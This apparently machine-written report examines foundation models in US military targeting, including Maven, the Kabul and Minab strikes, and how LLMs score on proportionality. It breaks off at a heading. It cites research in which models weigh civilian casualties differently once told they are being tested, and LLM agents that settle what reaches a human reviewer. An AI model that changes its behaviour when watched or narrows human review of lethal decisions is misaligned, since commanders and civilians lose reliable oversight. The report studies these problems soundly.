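# Using foundation models to reduce civilian harm in military targeting, with people deciding

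## How strikes are planned and where civilians are considered

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, confirm that the law allows the attack, and decide how to carry it out. Since late 2024, the US military has brought foundation models into this process. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Analysts and staff officers use foundation models to sort intelligence, suggest and rank possible targets, and draft briefs for commanders, who decide whether to strike.

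The same abilities could serve civilian harm mitigation, the measures that forces take before, during and after operations to prevent, reduce and learn from harm to civilians. A model that can search thousands of reports for signs of a weapons store can also search them for signs of a clinic. Analysts at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, have studied more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from two decades of operations. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) traces these cases to four kinds of failure. Often somebody held a detail that would have stopped the attack, but it never reached the person deciding. Forces knew much more about the enemy than about the civilians nearby. Staff acted on assumptions without evidence. Units did not consider ways they had of reducing the harm.

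### The targeting cycle

Militaries divide the work differently, but a proposed strike generally passes through seven steps: nomination, verification, an estimate of harm, legal review, approval, the strike itself, and assessment.

Planning a strike begins when analysts nominate a site or a person as a target. They draw on satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and informants' reports, and open a target record, the database entry that lists what the site is, who uses it and why forces may attack it. Every later step relies on this entry. If a building changed hands five years ago and nobody updated the record, later reviewers will assess a proposal based on who used the building before and what they used it for.

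During verification, staff try to confirm the record. The US standard is positive identification, which means "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful. In Just Security, an online journal of law and security, writers with military experience describe how commanders turn that phrase into concrete tests. When nobody can see the target, the rules of engagement might require two kinds of evidence, such as a phone intercept and earlier intelligence that the enemy will meet in the building. If a drone loses sight of a person it is following, the identification lapses and staff must establish it again.

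Staff also compare the nomination with the no-strike list, which names protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack unless the sites lose protection. Planners tailor the list to the operation, so it can include a factory whose destruction would release dangerous chemicals. A separate restricted target list covers lawful targets that forces may attack only under conditions set by commanders, such as only at night, when fewer civilians are likely to be around. Neither list covers a place until somebody has found it and entered it.

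Staff next predict the strike's harm to civilians and civilian property, using a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation (CDE). They look for civilians within reach of the weapon, change the plan to spare them where they can, and estimate how many remain at risk. The procedure starts from standard assumptions about how many people occupy a type of building at a given hour. Where analysts have observed a place over time and recorded who is there and when, staff use that record, called a pattern of life, instead of the assumptions.

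The estimate of civilian harm also determines who may approve a strike. In an example from Just Security, a forecast of two civilian deaths could move the decision from the ordinary targeting team to a one-star general. The US military has dropped the term "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value" for such thresholds, but the rules of engagement still limit how much expected civilian harm each rank may approve. An estimate that is too low therefore hides the danger to civilians and leaves the decision with someone more junior.

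Judge advocates, the lawyers who serve inside military commands, conduct the legal review. They examine whether the evidence shows that the target is lawful, whether the expected harm is excessive, and whether planners have taken the precautions available to them. They advise the commander, who approves the proposal, refuses it, or sends it back with conditions.

The duty to check for civilians continues after a strike is approved. The crew or operators may see something that was not in the target file, such as a bus pulling up. If this makes the attack unlawful, they or the commander must call it off or delay it. One drone can guide the weapon while a second watches for passers-by.

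After a strike, staff assess what it hit and whether it harmed civilians. Lewis and colleagues found that US assessments tend to underestimate civilian harm and follow no consistent method. Planners use the lessons of past strikes to correct later estimates, so these flaws can affect future strikes too.

### Planned strikes and urgent ones

How carefully staff can assess the risk to civilians depends on how much time they have. In a planned strike, which US doctrine calls deliberate targeting, they may have days or weeks to watch a site, run the full estimate and have a lawyer review the file. In dynamic targeting, they act on something that has just appeared, such as a missile launcher leaving a tunnel, and may have only minutes. When troops are under fire, there is even less time, and pilots, drone operators or the specialists who direct aircraft from the ground make a shortened "field"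 estimate of the harm. According to an article in Just Security, civilians are in most danger where there is least time to deliberate.

They add that the careful procedures described above grew out of counter-insurgency campaigns, in which a command might consider a few strikes a day. They expect many of these procedures to be unworkable against a strong state, because there would be too many targets, the pace would be too fast, and the enemy could spoil the information.

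Software has since made the two kinds of strike harder to tell apart. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 US bombing of Iran, said that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN). Planners used to prepare campaigns of that scale long in advance.

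### The legal duties

The written rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its main rules still bind them as customary law, which forms when states follow a practice and accept it as binding.

Article 48 states the basic rule of distinction, that parties to a conflict may attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those aimed at no specific military objective. Article 52 protects civilian property. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the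 circumstances at the time. A former barracks now used as a school must therefore be assessed as a school.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52 contains a matching presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. States have long disputed whether customary law includes the presumption, and the US government for years held that it did not. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Under either version of the manual, planners need positive evidence of military use before they can treat a building as a target, and a search that finds no sign of civilians does not provide it.

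Proportionality is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It appears in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57. Commanders are judged on what they knew or should have known when deciding, so an unexpectedly bad result does not by itself prove a violation. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The two have no common unit and are both hard to predict, so two honest commanders can reach different conclusions from the same information.

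Precautions are the feasible steps to verify targets and limit civilian harm. Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one likely to endanger civilians least.

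According to an article in Just Security, precautions protect civilians more on the battlefield than proportionality does, because they govern so many practical choices. The duty to take precautions is also the one AI is most likely to change, because it requires what is feasible, and that depends on the means available. A commander can reasonably say that no analyst had a week to read every report about a neighbourhood, but that excuse is harder to sustain once software can search the reports in minutes.

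### Foundation models and single-purpose detectors

Militaries used AI to analyze imagery well before chatbots. The usual tool was a detector, a model trained to find particular kinds of objects. To build one, developers collect thousands of images, have people mark every vehicle or aircraft in them, and train the model until it can mark new images the same way. For each object it finds, the detector returns a box around it, a label and a confidence score. It can only return labels it was trained on, so a detector trained on vehicles will not mark a playground, however clearly the playground shows.

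Developers train a foundation model on a wide range of material, and users set the task afterwards, usually by typing an instruction. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that reads and writes text. It can translate an intercepted message, summarise reports or draft a brief. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images, so an analyst can ask it in plain English whether a courtyard looks like part of a school.

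This flexibility makes foundation models harder to test than detectors. Testers can check a detector by running it on a set of labelled images and counting the misses, but a foundation model's task changes with each instruction. A good score at summarising reports is no evidence that the model can recognise a school from above. Its answers are also in fluent prose whether or not they are right.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

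A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information for a person who then decides. By contrast, the UN describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter that follows Palantir, points out that the AI now used in US targeting does not fit that description. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and even a treaty based on the UN description would not have covered targeting software.

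A system with a "human in the loop" cannot act until a person approves. With a "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes, so an attack goes ahead if that person does nothing. For example, a ship's defences may fire automatically at incoming missiles unless an operator stops them.

Neither phrase describes how carefully the person looks, so an officer who approves a list without opening the records is still in the loop. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Lyngaas notes, does not specify which levels are appropriate. The law also sets no explicit limits on where in the process a military may use AI.

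Decision support can still heavily influence an attack when a person makes the decision. Before a 2019 strike at Barisha, in Syria, AI picked out a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground ordered an attack on it, according to reporting by The Intercept that Banner and Backbone summarise.

### The Maven Smart System

The AI at Barisha came from Project Maven. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started the project in 2017 to analyse drone and satellite imagery. The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet* describes how it grew to identify targets as well. Google left in 2018 after its staff protested, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work. The US military now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence, nominate targets and route them for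 approval.

The software shows users a digital map of the battlefield. It helps them identify and select targets and pairs the targets with weapons, and every US regional command uses it, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump praises Palantir’s ‘war-fighting capabilities’ after Anthropic comparison*. The map draws on more than 160 intelligence feeds, according to an NPR interview reposted in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated in March 2026 how a user turns a detection on the map into an item in a workflow for military leaders to consider. Staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine separate systems.

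For years the AI in Maven was mostly computer vision, the detectors described above. The Pentagon began adding Claude, Anthropic's LLM, in late 2024, according to Ajker Patrika's *ইরানে মার্কিন হামলার কেন্দ্রীয় ভূমিকায় এআই, ব্যবহৃত হচ্ছে যেভাবে*, a Bengali summary of Washington Post reporting. People familiar with the system told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that analysts use Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then feed the data to LLMs for tasks such as identifying potential targets. They said officials also used the technology for the one-page briefs that go up the chain of command. These briefs matter for civilian protection because a commander who reads only the one page won't see any doubts the summary left out.

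*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported in May 2024 that a contract would extend Maven to thousands of users at five commands. A senior Pentagon official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable funding.

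### Use in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A strike on a school in Minab on the first day killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren.

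According to Ajker Patrika, Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates while planners prepared the campaign, and AI tools helped assess the results once the bombing had begun. It is less certain how much of the campaign's pace was due to AI. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, cautions in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that AI is not necessarily the reason for a thousand targets in a day.

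Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, labour per strike would fall from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's figures do not show how much of the verification, harm estimate and legal review is included in the four hours. People may still have time for that work if they do it separately, but 14 seconds per strike is far too little if it is part of the four hours.

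Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That is consistent with everything above. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, sees a different problem, which is that commanders use the systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. The reported uses in Iran fit this description, since they mostly concern finding, ranking and striking targets and hardly involve looking for civilians.

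### Which models Maven runs

The Pentagon no longer uses Claude. It set out to remove the model after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, but accounts of the timing conflict. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, until about a week before it announced that it had stopped. The department confirmed in October that it had stopped, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

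Michael said Maven users had tried replacing Claude with newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they liked better, and with xAI's Grok, which they found faster. In October, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He was describing the whole department, though, so the evidence of use in Maven is strongest for OpenAI's and xAI's models. He also said that users who build AI applications choose which models those applications run on. Two briefs from the same headquarters may therefore come from different models, and a reviewer assessing the reliability of one will first need to find out which model and version produced it.

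## Deciding which tasks a model may do and which stay with people

The mistakes people have made in targeting without foundation models help show what the models should do. Lewis and Ilachinski's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on CNA's studies of past civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and elsewhere. In most of the cases it reviews, the people who approved the attack had not expected it to harm any civilians. Better information might have changed many of those decisions, and models can help supply it. They are much less help in deciding how much harm is acceptable, which remains a question even when the information is good.

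### How past strikes went wrong

Lewis and Ilachinski trace accidental harm to two main causes. In a misidentification, forces attack civilians they have mistaken for combatants. In collateral damage, an attack on a real military target also hurts civilians nearby. Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, which they assumed were collateral damage, but incidents kept rising. CNA's analysts found that about half the cases were misidentifications, which more precise weapons don't prevent.

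Some misidentifications come from how people look or behave. One helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and thought they might be laying a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. Others come from mixing up two sets of people. A drone follows a combatant's car, a civilian's car takes its place on the screen, and nobody notices the swap. A mix-up can also happen when one team hands a target over to another and the second team looks at the wrong place.

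Collateral damage also tends to be unexpected. Families may be inside a building where no sensor can see them, or they may arrive after staff have finished the estimate. In recent US operations, the arrival of people on foot or by car in the last moments was among the leading causes of harm. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing, which narrows their view when they most need to see who is coming. Some crews in Afghanistan learned to zoom out again before deciding. The weapon may also miss or set off a second explosion, though these failures are less often connected with who is present.

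### The Kabul strike of August 2021

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 combined both causes. American forces were evacuating people through the city's airport and feared an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. They came to suspect Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation registered with the US government's development agency, and watched him from the air for eight hours. One of his stops was reportedly at the organisation's premises. Analysts wrongly concluded that a package in his car contained explosives, according to Common Dreams, which summarises reporting by The New York Times. The drone struck the car in a courtyard where his family was present.

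The strike killed Ahmadi and nine relatives. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to names and ages published by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties. Military analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that it had killed at least three children. Meanwhile, officials were telling the public they had no indications of civilian deaths.

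Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, led the Pentagon's review and interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported that he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team expected a bomber, so it read an aid worker's errands as preparations for an attack. He also found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound. The people watching at the time "100% did not pick up on the child," he told reporters, according to CBS News.

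The review found no violation of the laws of war and recommended no discipline. The full report is classified, and The Intercept (2021) noted that the public received a one-page summary. Central Command later released 66 partly redacted pages of its own investigation after a freedom-of-information request. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes a comment about those pages, which said that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see".

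General Said called the Kabul strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about drone strikes in general, because the team had so little time and faced such a serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that his own account gives reasons to doubt the methods behind the whole programme. CNA's figures support the article, since they show that misidentification and unnoticed arrivals were common in Afghanistan long before the evacuation. A tool that addressed these problems would therefore have been useful well beyond the Kabul strike.

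### The proposals to use AI as a check

RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023), a commentary by Alisa Laufer, Lucy Shearer and Joshua Steier, is an early argument for using foundation models to protect civilians. It builds on an earlier RAND finding that the Pentagon lacks the data and technology to detect risks to civilians or verify reports of harm. The relevant information is scattered across intelligence assessments, journalism, aid groups' reports and social media, and it changes faster than analysts can read it. A model could combine these sources, follow live reports from civilians, such as those Ukrainians have posted during the Russian invasion, and identify likely gathering places in satellite images. It could also give planners a "gut check" by comparing a proposed decision with past ones and flagging anything unusual.

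The commentary argues that models should supplement analysts and never replace them, because models lack human experience and reasoning about context, and because their data can mislead them. Elderly, poor and rural people post less online, so a model that relies on social media may overlook them, and an enemy can plant false reports. The second reason has held up better. The first weakens as models improve, but even a better model can't detect a family that left no trace in its data. The commentary reports no tests, so its claims about benefits still need to be checked.

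CNA's proposals are narrower and easier to test. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend starting with four functions:

- an alert when another person or vehicle enters the area around a target;
- a comparison of the images behind the harm estimate with newer ones, to catch changes such as extra vehicles beside a building;
- a warning that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew began following;
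- a search for protective symbols, such as the red cross and red crescent, that the crew may have missed.

After an alert about a protective symbol, the crew should still check whether the site is protected, because fighters may be misusing the symbol or the site may have lost its protection. Australia's armed forces have already run field experiments with such alerts.

Lewis and Ilachinski also asked whether AI could have helped in Kabul. An alert about the child might have given the crew a reason to pause, and they would have had two minutes to do so. But the alert alone would not have corrected the larger mistake, which was believing that Ahmadi was a bomber. The crew might have waited until the child had gone and then killed Ahmadi. A pattern of life for civilians would have been more useful. When a suspect's car stops somewhere, US analysts consider whether the place has links to a threat,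 but they had no matching process for places that suggest the driver is harmless. A search that identified the aid organisation's premises would have challenged the crew's belief about Ahmadi.

Whether a foundation model would have challenged that belief also depends on what the analysts asked it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research showing that language models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to think. If an analyst asks whether a package could be a bomb, the model may simply agree. It would be safer to ask what else the package could be, and what evidence would show that the driver is a civilian.

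### Finding, comparing, estimating and valuing

The tasks in these proposals differ in how easily a person can check the model's answer.

Software has its clearest advantage in finding signs of civilians in a large body of material, because it can go through every report about a district and monitor the edges of a video while the crew concentrates on the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two Palantir tools that do this. One searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using the no-strike list and any other data sets the user selects. The other can use AI to scan documents, photos and social media posts for signs of civilians, which the user confirms or rejects.

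People set the search radius and choose the data, which limits what the model can find. Somebody who knows the area also has to consider who is likely to be missing from the sources. If the model finds a possible clinic, an analyst can open the report and check, but an empty result shows only that those sources contained no sign the model could recognise.

A model can compare two things, such as last week's image and today's, or the car at noon and the car at four o'clock. Most of CNA's alerts are comparisons. This is one of the safer tasks to give a model, since a person can look at both items and see whether the reported difference is real. It is harder to tell what the difference means. Three more cars outside a house could belong to fighters or to wedding guests, and an analyst may need a phone call or another hour of watching to find out. RAND's "gut check" is also a comparison, but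 a weaker one, because the past decisions it uses include mistaken ones. Unless someone has corrected the records, a model could find that the surveillance of Ahmadi resembles earlier cases and falsely reassure the people deciding.

Estimating means predicting a quantity, such as the number of people in a building at nine in the evening. Lewis and Ilachinski found serious faults in current practice. The estimate describes one moment, and no standard process checks whether things have changed since. It relies on typical patterns of occupancy that war disrupts, so it can miss families sheltering in a district that the military believes is empty. Militaries also don't use the results of strikes to correct their estimation models. Software could take in more evidence and update the figure as the evidence changes. An estimate also has a right answer, even if nobody learns it until afterwards,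 so testers can measure how far off a model tends to be. People still need to judge whether the model's assumptions fit the building and whether the figure is certain enough to act on.

Valuing means deciding whether the expected harm is acceptable given what the attack would achieve. Investigators who examine the site afterward can't establish that destroying a bridge justified ten deaths. Testers can compare a model's verdict with the opinions of lawyers or commanders, but they can't check it against the outcome of an attack.

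Language models now do some of the work of finding alternative ways to achieve a mission, a task that Lewis and Ilachinski considered too open-ended for AI in their earlier work for CNA. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes COA-GPT, a US Army planning framework that uses GPT-4 Turbo to generate possible courses of action. A planner could ask such a system for options that put fewer civilians at risk, including options without a strike, and then judge whether they would work.

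### Whether the weighing must stay human

The usual legal argument is that the duty of proportionality falls on people. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, quotes the law professor Marco Sassoli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". A model can therefore neither obey the rule nor break it, so a person has to make the decision. Under this argument, a commander may still consult software, just as they may consult a lawyer, but may not adopt the software's conclusion without weighing anything themselves.

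A model can make part of a judgement even where a procedure requires human approval. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) examines LLM agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Developers can write rules for when an agent must ask a person, but an LLM then interprets those rules. The person may see only the cases that the software classed as doubtful, described in the software's terms, and may have no way to tell which part of the judgement the model has already made.

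Software can calculate whether civilian harm is excessive only if someone puts civilian deaths and military advantage on the same scale. Armed forces have used figures of this kind for years. Drinkall cites research by Gregory McNeal that put the threshold for sending a strike to the highest level of approval at 30 expected civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003, and reported a figure of 35 for Afghanistan in 2008. A person still had to decide whether the harm was excessive, both above and below the threshold.

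A limit on civilian casualties can easily turn into an allowance. Israel's military reportedly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept per senior Hamas operative from one to 15 during the war in Gaza, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Israel says that its analysts make the final decisions and comply with the law. Such a figure is a policy choice made in advance, and software would apply it to every target without anyone having to judge whether killing a particular operative that day was worth 15 civilian lives.

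Defenders of automation can reply that people also judge badly and inconsistently. What happened in Kabul supports them, and so does an account by Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general. In 2010 he was flying over an Afghan town where fighters were shooting at an American convoy. He says bombing their positions would have been lawful but would also have destroyed neighbouring buildings. The enemy fire did not seem to be doing much damage, so he and his wingman held back, and a gunship destroyed the positions 15 minutes later. Another crew, under the same rules, might have dropped the bombs.

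This reply refutes the claim that people should do the weighing because they are good at it. But to justify giving the weighing to a model, supporters of the reply would also have to show that models do it better or more consistently. Researchers have begun to test this, and the results so far are discouraging.

### Drinkall's simulated wars

Drinkall had language models run countries in simulated air wars. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six fictional nations, all controlled by the same model. On each turn, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30. The list included five kinds of strike on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The rest included sending messages, cyber operations and de-escalation. Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5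 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulations each, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian sites per simulation, and the dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use sites. Drinkall also gave each type of strike an expected death toll based on three historical attacks of that type, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

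| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models that differed statistically significantly in the number of civilian strikes, and no models differed significantly on dual-use sites. The rate of civilian strikes varied little by region. As the wars went on, the average expected toll of a dual-use or civilian strike rose from about 17 deaths in the first four turns to about 28 in the last five.

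The models tended to avoid civilian sites, but not reliably. In each simulation, six nations each chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices, and random picks from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. Gemini-2.5 made about 27 civilian strikes in total, all in five of its 30 simulations, an average of more than five in each of those. Someone who ran only a few simulations could easily have seen no civilian strikes.

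The experiment is weaker evidence about real targeting than it appears from the numbers. Half the options were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The models played national leaders and had no staff, lawyers or intelligence files. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, so a high rate of them shows only that many choices needed careful review. Militaries also adapt models for their own use, and the three that Drinkall tested are now old. The comparison between models is more useful because all of them faced the same situations. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk. In Maven, the people who build applications pick the models, and they may not have considered that they are also choosing that level of risk.

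### Later tests

Even some older models answer questions about the law well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military rules. GPT-4o, which Drinkall also tested, and Gemini 2.0 shared the best score, 95.4%, while the newer GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3%. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

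Li and colleagues tested models on something closer to the actual task. They turned engagements from conflicts since 1945 into 136 anonymised scenarios, with complications such as human shields and military targets beside protected sites, and asked nine models what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the decisions where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three small models of the kind that can run on a laptop complied in 31.0% to 38.5%, and their scores fell further when the researchers compressed them to save memory. The most common violation was disproportionate force, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27%.

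The leading models rarely made crude mistakes. Their errors were typically about proportionality in scenarios with several competing aims. Models that mentioned more of the applicable legal limits also complied more often, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations occurred because the model missed a limit. This suggests that software could usefully remind people of limits they may have overlooked.

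The scores call for some caution because the three judges were language models that were also among the nine under test, so Claude, GPT and DeepSeek each helped score their own answers. Three experts in military law first broke the principles down into checklists for the judges because, as Li and colleagues put it, language models have a "well-documented weakness in normative legal reasoning". A score for proportionality therefore measures agreement with the experts' checklist, and the experts made the value judgments when they wrote it.

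Chupilkin's experiment shows that one added sentence can shift a model's priorities. He asked 20 current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, including the chance of success, public support and whether civilian casualties would be low or high. He then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added, and average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Civilian casualties were the most influential fact for three of the 20 models without the sentence and for 12 with it. This was mainly because the chance of success and public support counted for less, while the weight on civilian casualties showed no clear change.

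A remark about testing changed how the models weighed identical facts, although starting a war is a different decision from approving a strike, and "high" casualties is a vague description. A model that looks careful in an announced test may weigh the same facts differently in a headquarters. Other simulations point to large differences between products. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, against 32.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, including Sonnet's.

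These tests show that a model's verdict can depend on wording and on which product is used, neither of which has anything to do with the people near the target. They don't show that models will always be worse than people at weighing harm, but together with the legal duty, they are a good reason to keep the weighing with the commander. A model can still set out the expected harm and the claimed advantage, and list legal limits and less harmful options. It should not call the strike proportionate, especially since people tend to accept a machine's conclusion.

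### The objection that foundation models are unfit for targeting

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, reject even this limited role for commercial models. They quote RAND's suggestion that models could analyse live public data in a conflict, and answer that such data is full of misinformation and deliberate deception. They add that models have tended to escalate conflicts in simulations. More broadly, they argue that foundation models are too inaccurate and too easy to attack. An enemy can plant material in web pages used to train a model, or craft inputs that make it give wrong answers. Safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of every component and its origin. Nobody can provide such a record for a model trained on much of the internet and adjusted by large numbers of workers.

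Khlaaf and colleagues also object to the use of personal data. Developers train commercial models on information about private individuals, which a military can then use to find and target people, or an adversary can extract and use. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Lavender and Gospel as a precedent. These Israeli systems used personal data to generate targets in Gaza, though they were not foundation models. The researchers want governments to consider separating military AI from commercial models altogether, but warn that purpose-built military models would still make mistakes and leak data.

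The best reply to the worries about accuracy and tampering is to let staff use a model's output to delay or question a strike, but never to skip a check or clear a target. A false alarm would then waste time, and if the model missed a family, the existing human checks would be unchanged. This is a stricter version of RAND's "supplement". It would not have saved Ahmadi if the model had missed the aid organisation, but it would not have put him in more danger.

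The restriction has limits. Staff who receive too many false alarms will stop reading them, and an enemy who learns what triggers an alert could fake signs of civilians around a weapons store. The objection also still stands for personal data, which the restriction does not address. Palantir suggests adding phone locations to its searches for civilians, and the same records could help someone hunt for a particular person. A force that collects such data to protect people would need to keep it away from the analysts who nominate targets, and outsiders would find it hard to verify that it had done so.

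Khlaaf and colleagues do not measure how often models or analysts miss civilians, so their paper does not show whether the two together would miss fewer. A force that wants to use a model has to test that itself.

### The objection that the checks do not suit a large war

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led US air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he embraces tools for finding civilians but does not think they apply to a war with China, where planners would face thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. The important targets would be infrastructure and military leaders. He says a senior Chinese commander would be deep in a bunker, where "collateral damage is not an issue".

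He also thinks caution does harm that its supporters ignore. In 2015, planners told him that a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve, partly because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. In Afghanistan, he says, restrictive rules made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asks how many people died as a result. This is a fair point about valuing, since refusing a strike can also lead to deaths, but it isn't a reason to avoid finding out who is in the building. Faster checks could shorten the delays he complains about.

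A Pentagon official who spoke to the magazine anonymously gave a different answer. The official said that speed puts civilians at greater risk, that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course into civilian areas, and that anything that made such a war slightly less disastrous would be worth considering. Deptula's examples include cutting lines of communication inside China. These lines include railways and bridges, which carry civilians, and a railway station has one of the higher expected death tolls among the dual-use targets in Drinkall's list. The school strike on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran suggests that civilians are still in danger when the enemy is a state.

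Deptula is right that careful human review of every target could not keep up at the scale he describes. Automated searches could, and they might be the only check that every target receives. But if staff then examine only the targets that the software flags, the software in effect clears every target on which it finds nothing. To avoid that, a commander has to keep enough people to examine unflagged targets too, or approve fewer strikes in a day.

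## Checking what a building is used for

Analysts may write a target record years before anyone acts on it, so the first check on a proposed strike is whether the record still describes the site. This ought to be one of the easier checks, because buildings change use slowly and usually show signs of it. US forces got this check wrong on 28 February 2026 in Minab, in southern Iran, when they struck a primary school that their database listed as part of a naval base.

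### Target records and no-strike lists

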